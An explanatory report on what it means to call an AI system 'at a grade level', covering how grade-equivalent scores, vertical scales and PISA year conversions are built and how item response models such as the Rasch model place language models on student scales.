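# Grade levels as a measure of AI: what school-test scores show and what they can forecast

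## What it means to say that an AI is at a grade level

Researchers, company executives and journalists often compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a student in a particular year of school. They might report that one system passed an eighth-grade science exam, or that another reminds its makers of a high-school student. These comparisons usually refer to American grades, each of which is one year of schooling. Children enter first grade at about six and normally finish grade 12, the last year of high school, by age 18, according to *The Structure of American Education*, a guide from the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). Eighth-graders are 13 or 14, according to a table in the parents' magazine *Your Teen*, and fourth-graders are 9 or 10.

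Someone who says "the model is at eighth-grade level in science" may mean that it passed a test written for eighth-graders, or that it scored what the typical eighth-grader scores. They may also mean, without having tested it, that talking to the model was like talking to an eighth-grader. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one of them can be true of a model when the other two are false.

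Suppose an eighth-grade science test has 40 questions. The education authority sets the pass mark at 26 right answers (65%), and the typical eighth-grader gets 24 right (60%). Three imaginary AI systems take the test, and a teacher then spends an hour with each.

| System | Right answers | Passed the test? | Scored like the typical student? | Did the teacher find it like an eighth-grader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
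| A | 36 (90%) | Yes | No, far above | No: it cannot read a bar chart or count objects in a story |
| B | 24 (60%) | No | Yes | No: it answers in single letters and cannot explain them |
| C | 16 (40%) | No | No, below | Yes: it talks, guesses and makes mistakes like a 13-year-old |

Each of these systems is at an "eighth-grade level" in one sense. The label understates system A's test performance and may overstate its other abilities. The typical student in the example fails the test. This can happen because an authority sets the pass mark by deciding what students ought to know, and many students may not know it.

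### A real case of each claim

The best-known case of a machine passing a school test is Aristo, a question-answering program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo correctly answered 91.6% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York State's eighth-grade science exam. Those questions make up only about a quarter of the exam. New York counts 65% as meeting its standards and anything over 85% as meeting them with distinction, but it applies those marks to a combination of the whole exam and laboratory work. The researchers called the comparison "somewhat loose".

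GeekWire, a technology news site, reported the result under a picture caption saying that Aristo had "matched an eighth-grader's ability to pass a science test". The caption compared Aristo with a student, but the researchers had compared it with the state's pass marks, which do not show how an ordinary eighth-grader does on the same questions. GeekWire also printed caveats from Peter Clark, who led the project. He said that Aristo could not answer questions that required reading a map or a bar chart, and that it struggled to work out what would happen to a plant if someone pulled off its leaves.

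Clark and colleagues tested Aristo for such gaps. In one test, a character picks up a football, drops it and then gets some milk, and Aristo had to say how many objects he is holding. It scored 6% on puzzles of this kind, where blind guessing among four options should give about 25%. It often chose "three", which was seldom right. However, the team had given Aristo no practice on these puzzles, and knew from other experiments that with practice it could do them almost perfectly. Language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next and can use that ability to answer questions, have also improved greatly since 2019. The weaknesses are those of one old system, but they still show that a high score on a test for 13-year-olds does not guarantee a skill that every 13-year-old has.

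*Alvorada-Bench* (2025) offers a clearer comparison with typical students than Aristo does. It compared the scores of 20 language models with those of the more than 4 million students who took ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam, in 2024. All 20 models beat the student baseline in languages, humanities and natural sciences, but the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it in mathematics. Even with good data on students, then, placing GPT-4.1 Nano at "the level of a Brazilian school-leaver" would understate its performance in three subjects and overstate it in mathematics.

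Judged resemblance is the most common of the three in public talk, and the loosest. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had "sort of felt to me like talking to a high school student", that GPT-4 was like a college student, and that GPT-5 was like an expert with a PhD, as the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. By November 2026 the comparison was with top scientists rather than students, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says*. A statement like this is a grade-level analogy, a loose comparison of a whole system with a student. It may be a fair impression from someone who has used the systems a great deal, but nobody else can repeat the measurement because it isn't based on a set of questions or a sample of students.

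### What a score needs before it means anything

The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, defines a standardized test as one that keeps the content, format and conditions, such as the time limit and the use of calculators, the same for everyone who takes it. This is meant to ensure that a difference between two scores comes from the test-takers and not from the circumstances. An AI system that skips the diagram questions has taken a different test from the students, even if the researchers copied the other questions exactly.

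The simplest result is the raw score, usually the number or percentage of questions answered correctly. System A's raw score is 36, or 90%. A raw score means little by itself, since 90% on an easy test may be worse than 50% on a hard one. Testers interpret it in one of two ways.

Testers can compare a raw score with other people's scores. The people in the comparison form the norm group, and the most familiar result is the percentile rank, the percentage of the norm group that scored at or below a given score. If system A gets 36 questions right and 960 of the 1,000 eighth-graders in the norm group got 36 or fewer right, its percentile rank is 96. The same answers would earn a lower rank in a stronger group. If 700 of 1,000 students at a selective science school scored 36 or lower, system A's rank there would be 70. The Michigan Assessment Consortium describes a test with one norm group for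 the general population and another for an urban one, so a student's raw score can have two percentile ranks. Equal gaps in percentile rank also don't usually reflect equal gaps in performance. ETS notes that the step from 90 to 95 nearly always reflects a bigger difference in performance than the step from 45 to 55, because so many students score near the middle.

Testers can also compare the score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, so that the result doesn't depend on how anyone else did. Specialists call the comparison with people norm-referenced and the comparison with a standard criterion-referenced. "It passed the eighth-grade test" is a criterion-referenced claim, and "it scored like an eighth-grader" is a norm-referenced one. The grade-equivalent score is norm-referenced. It gives the school year and month in which the typical student gets the same score on the same test.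 The Michigan consortium calls it "possibly the most misunderstood score used in educational testing".

AI researchers mostly compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks yield only a raw score. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* cites an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and remarks that almost nobody outside a small circle of specialists can tell what such a figure implies about work a person might do. (The OECD is an intergovernmental economic organization that also runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds.) A score on a school exam is easier to interpret, because real students have taken the exam and an education authority has decided what counts as a good result.

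The *Assessment Glossary* of the NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of the scores. Validity therefore applies to an interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself. An eighth-grade science exam may be an excellent guide to whether a 14-year-old is ready for high-school biology, because years of experience connect the two. The evidence from students does not settle whether the same score supports any conclusion about a language model.

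### Teachers and testers already disagreed

The term "grade level" caused confusion before it was applied to AI. Echternacht (1989), in *Interpreting Test Scores for Compensatory Education Students*, warned school administrators that teachers and testers used it differently. Teachers generally mean that a child can keep up with the class, while testers mean that the child scored at the 50th percentile rank. About half of all students score below that rank by definition, however good the schools are, and most of them are not struggling in class. Echternacht advised schools to avoid grade-equivalent scores or to define a range of satisfactory scores, and suggested treating anything between the 23rd and 77th percentile ranks as average.

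A third version of "grade level" appears in American public debate. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of students across the country and reports how many reach a level called Proficient. Education Next's *The NAEP Proficiency Myth* traced a claim that two out of three eighth-graders "cannot read or do math at grade level" to those reports, which contain no such finding. NCES's *NAEP Achievement Levels* explains that Proficient means competency over challenging material, not meeting grade-level expectations, which come from separate state tests. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets the NAEP levels, adds that being on grade level depends on local standards and curriculum, which can vary between school districts.

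So a child can be on grade level in one town while a child with the same knowledge is below it in another. Because "eighth-grade level" is not a fixed quantity, a careful claim that an AI has reached it has to name the exam and either the pass mark or the group of students the AI is compared with.

### Why people use grades for AI anyway

Even so, school tests appealed to AI researchers, and some argued for them in detail. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, wanted a measure of progress that was accessible, easy to understand and clearly measurable, and that progressed gradually from simple tasks to ones requiring a deep understanding of the world. School exams fit these criteria well. They include many kinds of question, so a single trick will not answer them all, and people outside the project write them, which makes it harder for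 researchers to choose questions that flatter their own system. Clark and Etzioni also required that the machine take the questions exactly as written. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute, had made a similar case to MIT Technology Review in *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015).

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that exam writers leave out whatever every child already knows. No science exam asks whether folding a watermelon would help to get it into a bag. Clark and Etzioni replied that many exam questions need such everyday knowledge indirectly. For example, answering a question about two plants, one by a sunny window and one in a dark room, requires knowing that a plant by a window gets light. The reply is fair, but it shows only that exams draw on common sense, not that they measure it. In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for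 People and Hard for Computers*, Davis (2015) instead proposed purpose-built questions at a fourth-grader's level about time, causes, the human body and scenarios that are impossible or pointless.

Outside research, grades appeal to people for simpler reasons. Nearly everyone has been to school and remembers roughly what eighth grade was like. Grades are also ordered and tied to age. Because a child moves up one grade a year, a reader who hears that an AI has gone from fourth grade to eighth already pictures growth, and can easily ask when it will graduate.

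Aristo shows how measuring progress in school years can mislead a forecaster. When the project began in 2014, its first system got well under half of the multiple-choice questions right even on fourth-grade tests. By 2019 Aristo was getting nine in ten right on eighth-grade tests, and the same system, with no retuning, scored above 83% on the corresponding part of the twelfth-grade exam. A forecaster who counted the progress from fourth to eighth grade as four grades in five years might have expected it to reach twelfth grade in about 2024. Clark and colleagues also ran Aristo on the 2017–19 exams, where it averaged 92.8% for fourth grade and 93.3% for eighth, so four years of schooling, which separate children widely, made no visible difference to its scores.

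Any claim that an AI is at a grade level raises three questions. The first is whether the number represents a pass, a typical student's score or somebody's impression. The second is whether a scale built on children keeps its meaning for a machine that never went through the grades in order. The third is what people could observe, apart from higher marks on school tests, if a prediction that AI will rise several grade levels in a few years came true.

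## How grade-equivalent scores are built for students

A test publisher builds a grade-equivalent scale by giving one test to children in several grades and recording the typical score in each grade. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a collection of free course books, describes the usual design. If the test is for fourth-graders, the publisher also gives it to third- and fifth-graders, plots the scores against grade, and draws a trend line. The publisher reads every grade-equivalent score from that line. Because the line extends beyond the tested grades, the publisher can report a score of 7.2 even if no seventh-grader took the test.

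### From right answers to a score of 7.2

Suppose a publisher writes a 40-question math test for fourth grade and gives it in spring to large samples of third-, fourth- and fifth-graders. In each grade it finds the median score, which half the children reach or beat. The figure before the decimal point is the grade and the figure after it is the month, on a school year of ten months. Central Rivers AEA (2017), a regional education agency in Iowa, explains that the median spring score in each grade gets the decimal .8, so the typical fourth-grader in spring scores 4.8. With invented numbers, the norm table might look like this:

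| Grade, in spring | Grade-equivalent score | Typical number right, out of 40 | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 17 | Tested sample |
| 4 | 4.8 | 23 | Tested sample |
| 5 | 5.8 | 27 | Tested sample |
| 6 | 6.8 | 30 | Extended curve |
| 7 | 7.8 | 32.5 | Extended curve |
| 8 | 8.8 | 34.5 | Extended curve |

A child who gets 25 right is halfway between the typical fourth-grader (23) and the typical fifth-grader (27), so the child's grade-equivalent score is 5.3. This interpolation assumes that children improve at a steady pace from one spring to the next, including over the summer.

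A child who gets 31 right has done better than the typical child in any grade that took the test, so the publisher has to use the extended part of the curve. On that part, the typical sixth-grader gets 30 right, which corresponds to a grade equivalent of 6.8, and the typical seventh-grader gets 32.5. A score of 31 is 0.4 of the way from 30 to 32.5, so the child's grade equivalent is 6.8 plus 0.4, or 7.2, which means the second month of seventh grade.

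That result depends on the curve the publisher chose. The tested children gained six points from third to fourth grade and four points from fourth to fifth, and the publisher assumed that the gains would keep shrinking. If it had extended a straight line at four points a grade, its estimate for the typical sixth-grader would be 31 points, and the same child with the same answers would score 6.8. Publishers also adjust the figures for grades they did test. Pearson's *Test norming*, a guide from a large test publisher, explains that sampling error makes scores progress unevenly from year to year, and that smoothing out this unevenness is a main aim of the work. The guide describes the process as involving both judgment and analysis.

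The child's own score is uncertain too. According to Echternacht, the standard error on most school tests is about 2.5 raw points, so a student's score will fall within a ten-point range about 95% of the time. For the child who got 31, that range runs from 26 to 36. In grade equivalents, it starts at about 5.5 and ends somewhere below the last row of the table, so it covers more than three grades, even though a score printed as "7.2" looks far more exact.

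### What the fourth-grader has not shown

If the child who scored 7.2 is in fourth grade, the score means that the child did as well on fourth-grade questions as a typical seventh-grader would be expected to do. It doesn't show that the child can do seventh-grade math, though the parents may conclude that it does. A fourth-grade test might cover multiplication and simple fractions but not negative numbers, so a child could get all 40 questions right without having heard of a negative number. The typical seventh-grader also does well on the test, but has had three more years of lessons that the test doesn't cover.

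*Self Test on GE Scores* (Hills, 1983) tested educators for this mistake with a true-or-false quiz about Tim, a sixth-grader with a grade-equivalent score of 9.2 in reading. One statement is that Tim scored well above the average sixth-grader. The others are that he reads as well as ninth-graders in the second month of the year, that those ninth-graders got scores like his on ninth-grade material, and that he could join a ninth-grade class. Only the first follows from the score. The others require evidence of how Tim handles ninth-grade reading, which a sixth-grade test doesn't provide.

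People make the same mistake with low scores. A seventh-grader who scores 4.2 on a seventh-grade test has done poorly for the grade, but the score doesn't show which fourth-grade skills the student has, or that fourth-grade lessons would help.

### One scale for several grades

Publishers that sell a separate test for each grade can avoid some of the guesswork of extending a curve by building a vertical scale, a single scale that links the tests. A third-grader and a sixth-grader can then take different tests and get scores on the same scale. A student's grade-equivalent score is the grade and month at which the typical student has the same scale score.

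*Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010), a teaching module for test developers, describes three ways to collect the data. Many of the publishers and states that build vertical scales put some of the same questions on the tests for neighboring grades. A publisher can also randomly assign children to take their own grade's test or a neighboring grade's, but few do, because many children then take a test that isn't meant for them. The third way is to write one extra test that covers the material of every grade and give it to everyone. The Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, a long-running American series, use this method. It ranks children of all ages on the same questions, but many questions are too hard for the youngest children and many are too easy for the oldest.

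The shared-question method links each grade to the next through questions that students in both grades answer. Briggs demonstrates it in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* with simulated students in grades 3 to 6. Each grade takes a 20-question test and shares ten of those questions with the grade above or below. Fourth-graders do better than third-graders on the ten questions they share, and an item response model, which estimates student ability and question difficulty together, converts the size of that difference into a distance between the grades on the scale. Briggs set the true distances between neighboring grades at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units, and the method's estimates were 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. Adding the estimates puts sixth grade about 1.8 units above third, although no sixth-grader answered any of the third-grade questions.

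The simulation came out so well partly because Briggs built the data to satisfy the method's main assumption, which is that a shared question is equally hard for equally able children in different grades. Real classrooms can break that assumption. If fifth-graders have just spent a month on fractions and fourth-graders have not started them, a fractions question will be harder for a fourth-grader than for a fifth-grader who is no better at math in general. Most methods also assume that the tests measure the same ability in every grade. Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021) point out that what a test measures may differ from grade to grade, and that almost all students master the low-level skills as they move up. Math is largely arithmetic in third grade and largely algebra in eighth, but a vertical scale treats them as different amounts of the same ability.

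A vertical scale therefore gives the 7.2 a better basis, because it links the fourth-grader's score to the scores of real seventh-graders. The 7.2 still doesn't show that the fourth-grader can do seventh-grade work, since the student answered only fourth-grade questions.

### A school year of progress shrinks with age

The typical student's grade-equivalent score rises by exactly one unit a year because publishers define the scale that way, but the amount students improve on the tests varies from year to year. Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, measured this improvement using publishers' data for seven national reading tests, six of which also covered math and science.

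They expressed each year's gain in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and when scores follow a bell curve about two-thirds of students are within one standard deviation of the average. On the California Achievement Tests, for example, the average reading score was 550 at the end of kindergarten and 614 at the end of first grade. The standard deviation was about 46 points, so the gain of 64 points came to 1.39 standard deviations. The averages across tests, with the 95% margin of error for reading, were as follows:

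| From spring to spring | Reading | Math | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 ± 0.21 | 1.14 | not available |
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 ± 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| Grade 2 to 3 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.36 ± 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Grade 4 to 5 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Grade 6 to 7 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
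| Grade 7 to 8 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Grade 8 to 9 | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Grade 9 to 10 | 0.19 ± 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Grade 10 to 11 | 0.19 ± 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 ± 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In reading, the step from first to second grade is about 16 times as large as the step from eleventh to twelfth. The later step is so small that its margin of error includes zero, and on two of the seven tests the twelfth-graders scored slightly lower than the eleventh-graders.

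Because the steps between grades are small, neighboring grades overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 17% of first-graders read at least as well as the typical second-grader. The share is about 40% for seventh-graders compared with the typical eighth-grader, and 48% for eleventh-graders compared with the typical twelfth-grader. The five steps from seventh to twelfth grade add up to 0.94 standard deviations in both math and reading, so about one seventh-grader in six would match or beat the typical student at the end of high school. The fourth-grader's 7.2 in math is not exceptional either, since by the same arithmetic about one fourth-grader in seven would score that high in spring.

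Bloom and colleagues suggest that broad tests like these may contain too little advanced material to measure what older students learn, so the scores don't show that high-school students learn almost nothing. A student who spends eleventh grade on chemistry and trigonometry may gain little on a general test of science and math. Students about to leave school may also not try very hard on a test that doesn't affect them.

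The figures compare different children in each grade rather than the same children a year apart, which could mislead if weaker students drop out. Bloom and colleagues checked this in two large city districts where they could follow individual students. The two methods mostly agreed to within a tenth of a standard deviation. The clear exception was from ninth to tenth grade, where comparing different children made the gain look much larger, probably because some weaker students had reached the age at which they could leave school. A later report, *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile*, found that gains also decline with age among low-scoring students.

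Because the steps shrink, a fixed difference in performance converts to more "years" as children get older. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives an example from a picture-vocabulary test that reports age equivalents instead of grade equivalents. At the low end, going from 50 right answers to 55 moves a child from 4 years 0 months to 4 years 4 months. Near the top, going from 165 to 170 moves a test-taker from 16 years 4 months to 18 years 2 months, a gain of 22 months.

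Schulz and Nicewander (1997), in *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth*, imagined a population in which the spread of ability is the same in every grade and average yearly gains get smaller. When they converted the students' abilities into grade-equivalent scores, the standard deviation rose from 0.68 of a grade in first grade to 2.0 grades in twelfth. A school looking at those scores would conclude that the gap between its strongest and weakest students had widened, even though the example assumed a constant gap in ability.

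They found the same thing with height, which is measured on an undisputed scale. In a long-running study of American boys, average height rose by 7.3 centimeters between the third and fourth birthdays and by 1.0 centimeter between the seventeenth and eighteenth. A 17-year-old boy who is one centimeter taller than average is therefore as tall as a typical 18-year-old, or "a year ahead". Between ages 13 and 18, the boys' heights became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 7.5 to 6.5 centimeters. But when heights were expressed as age equivalents, the standard deviation more than tripled, from 1.2 to 3.9 years.

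### How much of the pattern comes from the scale

Test developers have no unit that, like a centimeter, stays the same size all along the scale, so the size of a yearly gain depends partly on how they built the vertical scale. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) built eight vertical scales from the same reading answers by students across Colorado, varying the statistical model, the method of linking grades and the method of estimating ability. Gains shrank with age on all eight scales, but the amount of growth varied with the choices made.

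The measured difference between grades also depends on which shared questions link them. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, used data from a commercial math test for grades 3 to 7. Neighboring grades looked much further apart when linked through questions written for the upper grade than when linked through questions written for the lower one. The upper-grade questions also seemed less trustworthy as links, plausibly because the older children had been taught the material and the younger ones had not.

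These choices affect the results that American states publish. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared the vertical scales of 16 states. The average gain in reading from seventh to eighth grade was 0.29 standard deviations, close to the figure in the table above, but it ranged from 0.00 in one state to 0.66 in another. In Wyoming, fifth-graders scored lower in reading than fourth-graders. In two states, the first attempt at a scale gave a higher grade a lower average than the grade below it, so officials and their contractors decided to raise the higher grade's scores until the averages followed a smooth curve.

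According to Tong and Kolen, the developers of the Iowa tests assign each grade's median a value chosen in advance, so that yearly growth slows and students' scores spread out as they get older. The slowdown in growth with age on the Iowa tests therefore reflects the developers' decision.

There is strong evidence that yearly gains on broad school tests shrink as students get older, since the pattern appears across publishers, subjects and methods. The exact sizes of the gains are much less certain. Yearly reading gains are far larger in first grade than in eleventh, but the estimate that they are 16 times as large is not reliable.

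### PISA points and years of learning

The best-known current conversion of test scores into school years comes from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, wrote in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that 20 points are roughly a year of learning in reading, math or science. Average reading scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or 1.4 years by that rule. The OECD described the reading decline as "about one and a half years of learning" and the 22-point fall in math as just over one year.

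Research supports the 20-point rule. *How much do 15-year-olds learn over one year of schooling?*, an OECD working paper, compared 15-year-olds in two different school years in 18 countries and economies. School-entry rules decide which children are a year ahead, so the researchers could estimate what the extra year adds. The average was about one-fifth of a standard deviation, or about 20 points, since a standard deviation on PISA is roughly 100. Bloom and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.19 standard deviations in reading between ninth and tenth grade, using different tests and a different method.

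In the same paper, the estimates for single countries were very uncertain, and a year tended to add more in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. The rule is therefore more reliable for the OECD average than for any one country. American officials have still applied it, or something very like it, to the United States. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that Education Secretary Linda McMahon described a 14-point fall in US reading scores between 2022 and 2025 as a "seven-month loss in learning". At 20 points per ten-month school year, 14 points is exactly seven months.

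The word "loss" can also mislead, because the 15-year-olds who scored a year and a half lower in reading in 2025 were a different group from those tested ten years before. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* also applies the rule to students of the same age. It reports that students who don't use AI for certain kinds of schoolwork scored about 20 points higher in science than those who do, and describes them as around one year of schooling ahead. Both groups have been in school equally long, so "a year of schooling" here describes the size of the gap and doesn't explain its cause.

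That unit, like a grade-equivalent score, depends on the students' age. A fall of 28 points is about 0.28 standard deviations. At the pace of reading growth between first and second grade, children make up that much in about three months of a school year. At the pace between ninth and tenth grade it takes about a year and a half, and at the pace between eleventh and twelfth it would take more than four and a half years. PISA tests only 15-year-olds, so the OECD has good reason to use their pace. But most readers of a headline that converts points into years will not know that the conversion depends on that choice of age.

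### Warnings from the profession, and the case for the scores

Professional bodies and test publishers have warned against grade-equivalent scores for decades. In 1981 the International Reading Association, an organization of reading teachers and researchers, passed a resolution urging those who give standardized reading tests to "abandon the practice of using grade equivalents", for individuals and groups alike. MetaMetrics' *The Hippocratic Oath and Grade Equivalents* quotes the resolution with approval. MetaMetrics sells a competing scale, the Lexile, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. (A handout from the same company dates the resolution to 1991, but the handout's own reference list cites an announcement from 1981.)

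Even Pearson, which publishes tests that report grade-equivalent scores, advises against using them to diagnose a child or decide on a placement, and warns against adding, subtracting or averaging them. Averaging fails because the units are unequal. If one student scores 2.0 and another 12.0, the average is 7.0, but a seventh-grader's performance is much closer to a twelfth-grader's than to a second-grader's.

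Grade-equivalent scores from different tests are not interchangeable. MetaMetrics' *Should I compare grade-equivalent scores from more than one reading test?* points out that each publisher uses its own norm group and that nothing links the groups. If one publisher's fourth-graders were stronger readers than another's, a child would need to read better to score 4.8 on the first test than on the second.

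One argument for grade-equivalent scores is that people want them. A parent may not know what "a scale score of 614" means, but "about the end of first grade" makes sense at once. Critics answer that parents only think they understand. A 1990 textbook by the psychologist Anita Woolfolk, quoted on a SUNY Cortland teaching page, reported that most educators and psychologists think the scores should not be used at all because people misread them so often. Tong and Kolen hold that the purpose of a score scale is to help people interpret results. By that standard, a scale that regularly leads parents to the wrong conclusion fails, however carefully the publisher built it.

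Grade-equivalent scores also have a technical defense. H. D. Hoover, one of the developers of the Iowa tests, argued in a 1984 article that they were the most appropriate scores for measuring development in elementary school, which set off a years-long dispute with other test specialists. Schulz and Nicewander, who took up that dispute, accept that a test can only put performances in order, so any scale that keeps the order is as legitimate as any other, including those from item response models. This helps Hoover's side because, on that view, the widening spread of grade-equivalent scores is no more an illusion than the constant spread on another scale. The widening spread also fits the common belief that strong students pull further ahead each year. The argument means that grade equivalents can't be called simply wrong, but it gives no reason to prefer them. It also weakens every claim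 about how much a student has grown, including claims in grade equivalents.

The defense is most convincing for young children whose scores are near their own grade. A second-grader who scores 3.1 on a second-grade test is being compared with third-graders whom the publisher probably tested, and children that age progress enough in a year to distinguish the gain from the test's error. Neither is true for a fourth-grader who scores 7.2, and both become less true through middle and high school. Some publishers limit the scores they report. One of the writing tests Pearson describes, for example, gives no grade-equivalent scores above grade 6.

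## How an AI system is placed on a student scale

Researchers compare an AI system with students in three ways, each more rigorous than the last. The first is to report the share of questions the system got right on a grade-level test. The second is to compare that share with the students' share on the same questions. The third is to estimate the system's ability with item response theory, which also accounts for how hard students found each question. Even the third gives only a rank among students in one grade, unless the test-makers have linked the grades with a vertical scale.

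### Right answers, with and without students to compare

In *Alvorada-Bench*, the Brazilian study, the 20 models averaged 86% on ENEM questions and 61% on questions from the entrance exam of IME, a military engineering institute. The study compares models with students only on ENEM, so a reader can't tell whether 61% would be a poor or an excellent score for an IME applicant.

*The Invalsi Benchmarks* (Puccetti, Cassese and Esuli, 2024) compared ten models with Italian students, using questions from the national tests that schools give to children of different ages. On multiple-choice questions in math, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, got 70% right and the students got 53%. In Italian, the model got 90% and the students got 62%.

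The students' results by grade show why the comparison group matters. On multiple-choice and true-or-false math questions combined, second-graders got 55% right, eighth-graders 62% and tenth-graders 51%. Tenth-graders know far more math than second-graders, but their test is harder. A model that gets 55% on both tests therefore matches the typical second-grader on one and slightly beats the typical tenth-grader on the other.

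The Italian comparison is approximate because the students and the models did not answer the same questions. The students' averages include questions with images, which the models skipped. Where students had to work out a number, the models chose from a list of options. Puccetti and colleagues accept that these differences rule out a rigorous statistical comparison.

Even when the questions match exactly, percentage points are an awkward unit because equal gains can remove very different shares of a system's errors. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% removes about a fifth of them, while one from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths.

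### The Rasch model

Item response theory replaces the percentage with an estimate of ability. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, published in 1960 by Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and uses the gap between them to predict the chance of a correct answer, P:

P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which introduces a test built on the model, explains that the chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so someone who gets 90% right has odds of 9 to 1, or 2.20 logits. The formula means that the log odds of a correct answer equal ability (θ) minus difficulty (b).

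The imaginary eighth-grade science test from the start of this report had 40 questions, and the typical student got 60% of them right. For simplicity, this example assumes that all 40 are equally hard and sets the typical student's ability, θ, at zero. Getting 60% right means odds of 1.5 to 1, or 0.41 logits. Since θ is zero, the questions' difficulty, b, must be −0.41. System A got 90% right, or 2.20 logits, so its ability is 2.20 − 0.41, or 1.79.

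To turn that ability into a percentile rank, we need to know how widely students' abilities spread around the average. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, 96% of students fall below 1.79, so system A is at the 96th percentile. The table shows the ranks for other scores and for a standard deviation of two logits.

| Share correct | Ability (θ) | Percentile rank, if students' standard deviation is 1 logit | Percentile rank, if it is 2 logits |
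|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing among four options) | −1.50 | 7 | 23 |
| 40% (system C) | −0.81 | 21 | 34 |
| 60% (system B) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% (system A) | 1.79 | 96 | 81 |
| 99% | 4.19 | above 99.9 | 98 |
| 100% | no finite estimate | none | none |

A perfect score has no finite ability estimate. The estimate is the ability that makes the test-taker's answers most probable, and if the answers are all correct, a higher ability always makes them more probable, so the estimate rises without limit. Estimates close to this ceiling are also very unstable. On the 40-question test, a system with 38 right answers has an estimated ability of 2.54 logits, and one more right answer raises the estimate to 3.26.

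Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the researcher estimates a separate b for each question and has a computer search for the θ that best fits all the answers. On a given set of questions, though, two test-takers with the same number right always get the same Rasch ability, whichever questions they missed.

### What the percentile rank assumes

System A drops from the 96th percentile to the 81st if the standard deviation of students' abilities is two logits instead of one, so the assumed value needs evidence. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 4.0 logits for people's digital skills on computers and 2.9 on mobile devices. At 2.9 logits, system A would be at the 73rd percentile. These results show that a standard deviation of one logit can't be taken for granted, but they don't indicate how widely eighth-graders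 vary in science, because the two scales used graded ratings rather than right and wrong answers.

NAEP's analysts also start from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which NCES describes as an arbitrary choice of origin and unit. This is harmless in NAEP's model because each multiple-choice question has its own slope, a number for how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability, and the slopes would change to compensate for a different unit. The Rasch model gives every question the same slope, which fixes the unit as one logit. The spread of the students' abilities in logits therefore has to be measured, and that requires individual students' answers, not just the percentage who got each question right.

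The Rasch model also leaves out guessing. In the table, a program that picks answers blindly still ranks above 7% of students. NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model* gives the formula that NAEP uses for multiple-choice questions:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here a is the slope and c is the chance that a student of very low ability picks the right option. Suppose c is 25% on every question of the science test, and the slope is the same as in the Rasch model. System A's ability then rises from 1.79 to about 2.0, and its rank rises from the 96th percentile to the 98th. The blind guesser no longer has a finite ability. Guessing matters most for weak systems because their right answers include more lucky guesses.

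Brazil's education authority uses a model of this kind to score ENEM. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto applied the official slope, difficulty and guessing values for the 2022 and 2023 exams to the answers of ten language models. OpenAI's o3 got 94% right and had an estimated ability of 2.74 on a scale that assumes a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The official values are a firmer basis than the Rasch shortcut because the authority estimated them from real candidates' answers.

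Taschetto and Fileto also avoided infinite estimates by assuming, like the Brazilian authority, that abilities follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values improbable before any answers are considered. In a second analysis, which scored each subject separately, o3 answered every human sciences question correctly and received an ability estimate of 2.79. That estimate depends partly on the assumption, because a perfect score doesn't show how much harder the questions could have been before o3 missed one.

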